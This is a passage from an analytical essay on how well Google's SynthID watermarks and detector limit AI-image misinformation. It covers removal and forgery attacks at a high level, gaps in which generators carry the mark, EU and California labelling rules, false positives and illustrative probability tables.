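Removing watermarks lets about 5,000 fakes through, but a report that an image is watermarked stays almost as trustworthy as before. Forging watermarks on 100 photographs makes such a report about eleven times as likely to be wrong. A forger would also choose which photographs to mark, presumably ones that embarrass somebody powerful rather than a random 1%.

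A detector can wrongly flag an image even when nobody has forged a watermark. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had flagged five images from politicians who said they had not used AI.

Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, warns of false confidence in content that a system labels as genuine. SynthID never certifies a picture as genuine, but users may conclude that it is when SynthID finds no watermark.

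In April 2026, a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID and shown that people could strip its marks from AI images or insert them into other pictures. Google denied the claim. Weatherbed (2026) answered her title question, *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, with "Kind of, but not really." The developer conceded that the mark was weaker but not gone.

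The concession about removal matters more to Google than to a deceiver, who needs only to get past the detector and doesn't care what traces remain. Gowal and colleagues explain that DeepMind can update the decoder at any time but can't change how the encoder marked a picture already in circulation. If an attack only weakens a mark, a better decoder may find it later.

Forgery is a harder problem to fix than removal. A new encoder protects only new pictures, and the detector must still recognise older marks, including any that attackers have learned to imitate. The developer's claim about inserting watermarks would therefore be more serious, if true, than the claim about removing them. It would take an independent test to establish how often a copied mark would deceive the current detector, because the developer's claim and Google's denial do not settle this.

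To make forgery harder, DeepMind penalises marks during training if they would still work after being transferred to another picture. Gowal and colleagues also explored storing a compact numerical fingerprint of each picture that Google's models make. The detector could then accept a mark only if the payload was correct and the picture matched a stored fingerprint. A news photograph with a forged mark would fail the fingerprint check, because Google would have no record of making a similar picture.

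The extra checks have drawbacks. Google would have to store fingerprints for a huge number of pictures, and chance matches become more common as the collection grows, so Google might have to delete older entries. Relying on the payload also misses some genuine marks. When Gowal and colleagues detected SynthID-O by its payload alone, the share of marks found after the most severe combined edits fell from 98% to about 92%.

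### Whether "difficult and expensive" is enough

Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they tried to make key attacks "as difficult and expensive as possible". They distinguish attackers who have a copy of the models from those who can only submit files and see the results. Because Google keeps the image models private, they focus on the second group and mainly try to ensure that its attacks would take too much computing power to carry out at scale. They say they tested SynthID against simulated attackers during development, but the results they report are for ordinary edits, so readers cannot tell how much computing power an attack would take.

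Since Gowal and colleagues published their paper, Google has opened the SynthID Detector to everyone. Public access lets anyone check a file, but it also lets an attacker learn something from every result. One defence the researchers name is to limit how quickly anyone can submit files.

DeepMind's aim is probably enough for casual fakes. Someone who makes a hoax picture in Gemini as a joke, or a supporter who passes on a flattering fake of a candidate, has little reason to spend time or money removing the watermark. The main threats to the watermark in these cases are cropping, compression and screenshots, which SynthID handles well on the evidence so far.

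Raising the cost of an attack discourages someone who wants to remove the watermark from a million pictures, but a political operative may need only one, in the last week of a campaign, and can spend a lot on it. The cost can also fall sharply once somebody has worked out an attack and shared it, because later users pay only to run it. The operative could also avoid the watermark altogether by using a generator that doesn't add one.

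How much this weakens the premise that marks survive depends on whether one counts fakes or views. Suppose that 95 of every 100 marked fakes come from casual users and keep their marks, while the other five come from people who succeed in removing them. The survival rate is then 95%. But if those five are skilfully made, spread widely and attract half of all views of the fakes, a check would find a mark for only half of those views.

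## Whether a watermark check limits misinformation

However well a watermark survives editing, checking for it cannot catch a fake that was never watermarked. Pichai conceded in May 2026 that the scheme needs more partners, and OpenAI's decision to join has already made a difference. In September, people shared a picture of the British home secretary wearing a keffiyeh as a hijab. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) reports that the picture contained a SynthID mark showing it came from OpenAI's tools. A year earlier, the same picture would probably have had no SynthID mark.

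### Which generators leave a readable mark

The popular generators Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Kling, a video model, do not apply SynthID, according to gen-ai.news' *Google Opens SynthID AI Detection to the Public* (2026). The Next Web reports that Anthropic doesn't take part either. The videos Kling makes may well carry another mark that Google's tools can't read, because Kling's maker is Chinese and China requires both visible and hidden labels on AI-made media. Anthropic is adding its own watermark to the text that new Claude models write.

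A watermark doesn't help someone check a picture if their tool can't read it. This can happen even with SynthID marks. In July, Schenk (2026) pointed out in *Warning* that Gemini recognised only marks from Google's own tools, so anyone checking a ChatGPT picture had to use OpenAI's website. The public Detector has read partners' marks since October, but Google's help page for the Gemini app still gives the old limit. If the page is up to date, the same ChatGPT picture could get a negative result in one Google product and a positive one in another.

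Models with downloadable weights, the numbers a model learned in training, are the hardest to watermark reliably because anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computer. SynthID's image encoder is a separate program that works on the finished picture, and its text version changes how the software picks each next word. Someone running a model at home can leave out either step. A developer could train the model itself to produce marked output, but users can retrain it, which may weaken the mark. Stable Diffusion's weights are downloadable, and a partnership with its developer would not reach the copies people already have.

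People who set out to deceive can also choose their generator. Suppose that tools that add a readable watermark make 90% of all AI pictures, but deceivers use them only half the time. Coverage would then be 90% for all AI pictures but only 50% for those made to deceive, which matter most.

### Europe's marking rule

A law can reach companies that won't join voluntarily. *Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp, 2026) explains that Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to make certain outputs detectable by machine. Anda Bologa, writing for the policy think tank CEPA, says the new rules took effect in summer 2026. She says companies must mark deepfakes and other AI content on topics of public interest, such as politics, health and security, unless the content has had genuine human review or editorial control. According to the Japanese technology digest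 TechFeed, the law lets each company choose its method, including hidden marks such as SynthID.

Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, argues in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) that the rule is aimed at the wrong problem. He says the feared wave of deepfakes never arrived and people have correctly called out most AI-altered content. In his view, the rule gives people hostile to any use of AI a tool for accusing others. A watermark shows only whether someone used AI "at all", so a writer who asked a model to review a draft could look the same as one who had it write everything.

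Part of Masnick's complaint is more about Anthropic than the law. The rule's code of practice exempts text that a model has only cleaned up, translated or spellchecked, but Anthropic marks that text too, and does so worldwide. The company says it has no durable way to limit the mark to users in the EU, which Masnick finds hard to believe. He concedes that separating exempt text from other text would be difficult, and that lightly edited text is less likely to show the mark.

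His claim that deepfakes are a minor problem looks weaker. AI-made false content now accounts for nearly a quarter of everything the British charity Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). Fact-checkers choose what to examine, so this figure doesn't measure AI's share of all misinformation, and Full Fact itself asks how many of these items cause harm. But it is a large share for a threat said not to have materialised. Watermarks also helped to expose some of the fakes that people have identified, including the one of the home secretary, so the exposure of these fakes is a poor argument against watermarking.

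Bologa shares Masnick's worry about text but sees good reasons to mark media. A fake recording of a politician or a cloned voice authorising a bank transfer misleads people into believing that the event happened, whereas polishing an essay with a model does not. California's law makes the same distinction, requiring large providers to put origin information in AI-made images, video and audio, but not in text. Masnick's objection therefore only slightly weakens Pichai's case, which is mostly about pictures and video. The European rule faces a harder problem, because it can bind a company but will rarely reach someone running a downloaded model at home.

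### When the detector finds a mark

A positive result means that AI made or edited at least part of the file, but it does not show how much. According to Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*, Google told the charity that a mark cannot distinguish a wholly new image from an altered photograph. A politician's portrait with a litter bin removed from the background could therefore get the same result as an image of a scene that never took place. Video results are somewhat more precise because Gemini identifies which parts of a clip contain the mark, though the mark may not run through the whole of each part.

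A positive result also doesn't show who made the file, what they intended or whether the caption is true. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* warns against treating a watermark in text as incontrovertible evidence of wrongdoing, and the same caution applies to a retouched photograph. But if a post presents a picture as an untouched photograph, a genuine watermark shows that this is false.

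### When the detector finds nothing

Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the help page for the Gemini app, says a negative result means that the image or video "wasn't created or edited by Google AI", but that another company's AI could have made it. The warning about other companies' AI is sound, but the claim about Google AI is too strong, because the same page says the detector may miss a watermark after many alterations. It would be more accurate to tell users that the tool found no watermark it can read.

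The page also describes an unclear result, which may mean that the picture is too simple to hold a watermark or that the AI edit was too small to leave one. Reporting an unclear result is more honest than giving every file a yes or a no, but the check may still miss small edits that matter, such as a changed number on a document.

A negative result is more reassuring when a larger share of AI-made pictures carry a watermark the detector can read. Suppose a viewer thinks a picture is equally likely to be AI-made or genuine, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked pictures.

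| Share of AI fakes with a mark the detector can find | Chance of AI if it finds a mark | Chance of AI if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.5% | 44% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 33% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 17% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 5% |

*Illustrative calculation, not measured results.*

A positive result is strong evidence at every level of coverage. At 20% coverage, a negative result lowers the chance that the image is fake only from 50% to 44%, so it doesn't prove that a photograph is genuine. The coverage that matters is that of the fakes people are likely to see in such a post, and it is probably lower than Google's totals suggest.

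Ziv argued in TIME on 25 August 2026 that false confidence in the results may leave people worse off. Six weeks later, when the Detector opened, iMagazine's *Detektor SynthID od Google to pułapka. Da złośliwym aktorom najlepszy certyfikat autentyczności* (2026) made a similar argument about it. Its Polish headline calls the tool a trap that will give malicious actors the best certificate of authenticity. They could make a fake with a generator that doesn't add a SynthID watermark, run it through Google's site, and post the result beside it to show that no watermark was found.

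The tool could do more harm than good if it makes people trust unmarked fakes more. Suppose people believe half of the fakes they see, and the detector finds a mark on 20% of all those fakes. If everyone checks, they reject that 20%, and they end up believing more fakes than before only if they believe more than 62.5% of the rest (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). If the detector finds a mark on more than half of the fakes, people believe fewer than before even if they trust all the rest. Ziv's worry is therefore most serious while the detector finds few fakes, and it weakens as each large generator adopts the watermark.

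Content Credentials on genuine photographs would help with the doubtful cases, but the digital-rights group EFF points out that most images on the internet will have neither these nor a watermark. A check would return no information for both an old holiday photo and a fake from a generator that doesn't watermark its images.

### When the detector is wrong

On 21 October 2026, two weeks after the public launch, Full Fact reported that Google had updated the Detector after its investigation of the five disputed flags on politicians' images. The tool had described the images as "made or edited" with AI, which the people who posted them denied.

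Several causes would fit these facts. The decoder may have detected a mark that wasn't there, or the website may have reported the decoder's result badly. Someone may have used a phone or photo app with a built-in AI feature without thinking of the result as AI-edited, in which case the detector was right and the denial was honest but mistaken. A poster may also have lied. The update suggests that Google found something to correct, but how to interpret the five cases depends on whether Google changed the decoder or the wording of results.

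Chance alone is an unlikely explanation unless someone checked a lot of images. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, five wrong flags would require about 5,000 unmarked images on average. DeepMind set that rate in its research, but Google has not published one for the public tool. If the tool's rate is higher, five errors would be less surprising.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% becomes a problem when a platform scans everything. If 1% of a million pictures were AI-made and half of those had a readable mark, the detector would correctly flag 5,000 pictures and wrongly flag about 990 others, so roughly one flag in six would be wrong. A larger share of the flags would be right if people checked only pictures they already had reason to suspect.

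The software around the decoder can cause errors. In July, a fault made Gemini repeat its first result for later files. A false positive rate for the decoder would not have included the resulting errors.

A watermark detector still has an advantage over a classifier, because darkness and blur alone should not cause it to flag a real image. The head of ZeroGPT, which sells a classifier, told NewsGuard in May 2026 that resizing, compression, blur or unusual lighting could cause its tool to flag real images. He added that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities.

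Masnick notes that people caught behaving badly on video already blame deepfakes, usually without success. If Google wrongly flagged a real video as AI-generated, that excuse would be more believable.

### Who checks, and with what

By May 2026, users had run about one check in the Gemini app for every 2,000 images and videos that carried a mark, although some checks will have been of unmarked files or of files that others had already checked. TalkAndroid's *It's official* gives the number of checks as 50 billion instead of 50 million, which looks like a mistake, since 50 billion checks would take 137 years at October's rate of about a million a day.

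Google has made checking easier by adding it to Chrome's right-click menu and to Circle to Search, its tool for looking up something on a phone's screen. The Gemini app still limits each user to about ten image checks in 24 hours, which is plenty for a curious reader but too few for a local reporter on election night.

The number of checks understates the watermark's effect, because one check can inform many people. Snopes fact-checkers found the mark in the fake picture of Mitch McConnell in hospital, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026), and people who read about it did not need to upload the file themselves. If 1% of viewers check a fake and half of the others hear the result, about half of all viewers learn the truth. However, corrections come late and do not reach everyone who saw the original. The McConnell picture had already spread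 widely by the time Snopes identified it.

Many people also ask a chatbot instead of using a detector. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) describe how Filipinos asked one about a viral photograph of a lawmaker caught up in a corruption scandal. The chatbot failed to recognise the picture as a fake, even though it had generated it. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial in which it asked chatbots about false claims. Most of the models wrongly identified an AI-made picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. A chatbot's answer can look the same to a user whether it comes from general knowledge or a watermark check, so putting Google's checker inside Gemini makes the two easy to confuse.

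A visible label requires no check, but on 14 August 2026 Google began letting users switch off the visible watermark on images, videos and music from Gemini. Android Authority's *Google now lets you remove the watermark from Gemini's creations* (2026) reports that Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, had asked users for their biggest complaints, and removing the mark was among the ten most popular requests. The invisible SynthID mark and the Content Credentials stay in the file. Thurrott quotes Woodward as saying the visible mark remains in countries where the law requires it.

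TechFeed reports that Woodward presented the change as a balance between creative control and safety, but objects that AI content will now be harder to spot. Google had previously treated visible marks as a safeguard. When PoliticsHome asked what was being done about AI video, a Google spokesperson mentioned the visible watermark on clips from Veo, the company's video model, alongside SynthID.

Removing the visible logo makes little difference against determined deceivers, who could always crop it out or paint over it. It matters more for casual fakes, such as a joke picture that a friend reposts without saying it is a joke. Strangers could have seen from the logo that the picture was AI-generated, but now they have to check for the hidden mark. The change was a step backwards for a company whose chief executive argues for transparency, though a small one if social networks start reading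 the hidden mark and showing their own label.

### What people do with the answer

Google's figures measure the number of checks, but not whether those checks changed anyone's mind. A label could make people doubt an accurate AI illustration, and they could trust the miscaptioned flood photograph because it has no label.

Sometimes the result of a watermark check makes no difference to the person spreading the picture. When The Intercept asked about the photograph for which Gemini had given three different answers, the White House did not dispute that someone had doctored it. "The memes will continue," a spokesperson said. A watermark could still inform a viewer who thought the picture was real, but it would have little effect on people who shared it as mockery and did not care whether it was real.

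A watermark check is more useful when it supports evidence about the event itself. In November 2026, a picture appeared to show extensive damage to a tower in Saudi Arabia after an attack. OpenAI's detector identified it as made with the company's tools, and Full Fact's *AI picture of Saudi tower attack circulates online* (2026) also found that it did not match official images of recent attacks. That comparison challenged the claim about the damage, and would have done so even if the picture had come from a generator that doesn't mark its images.
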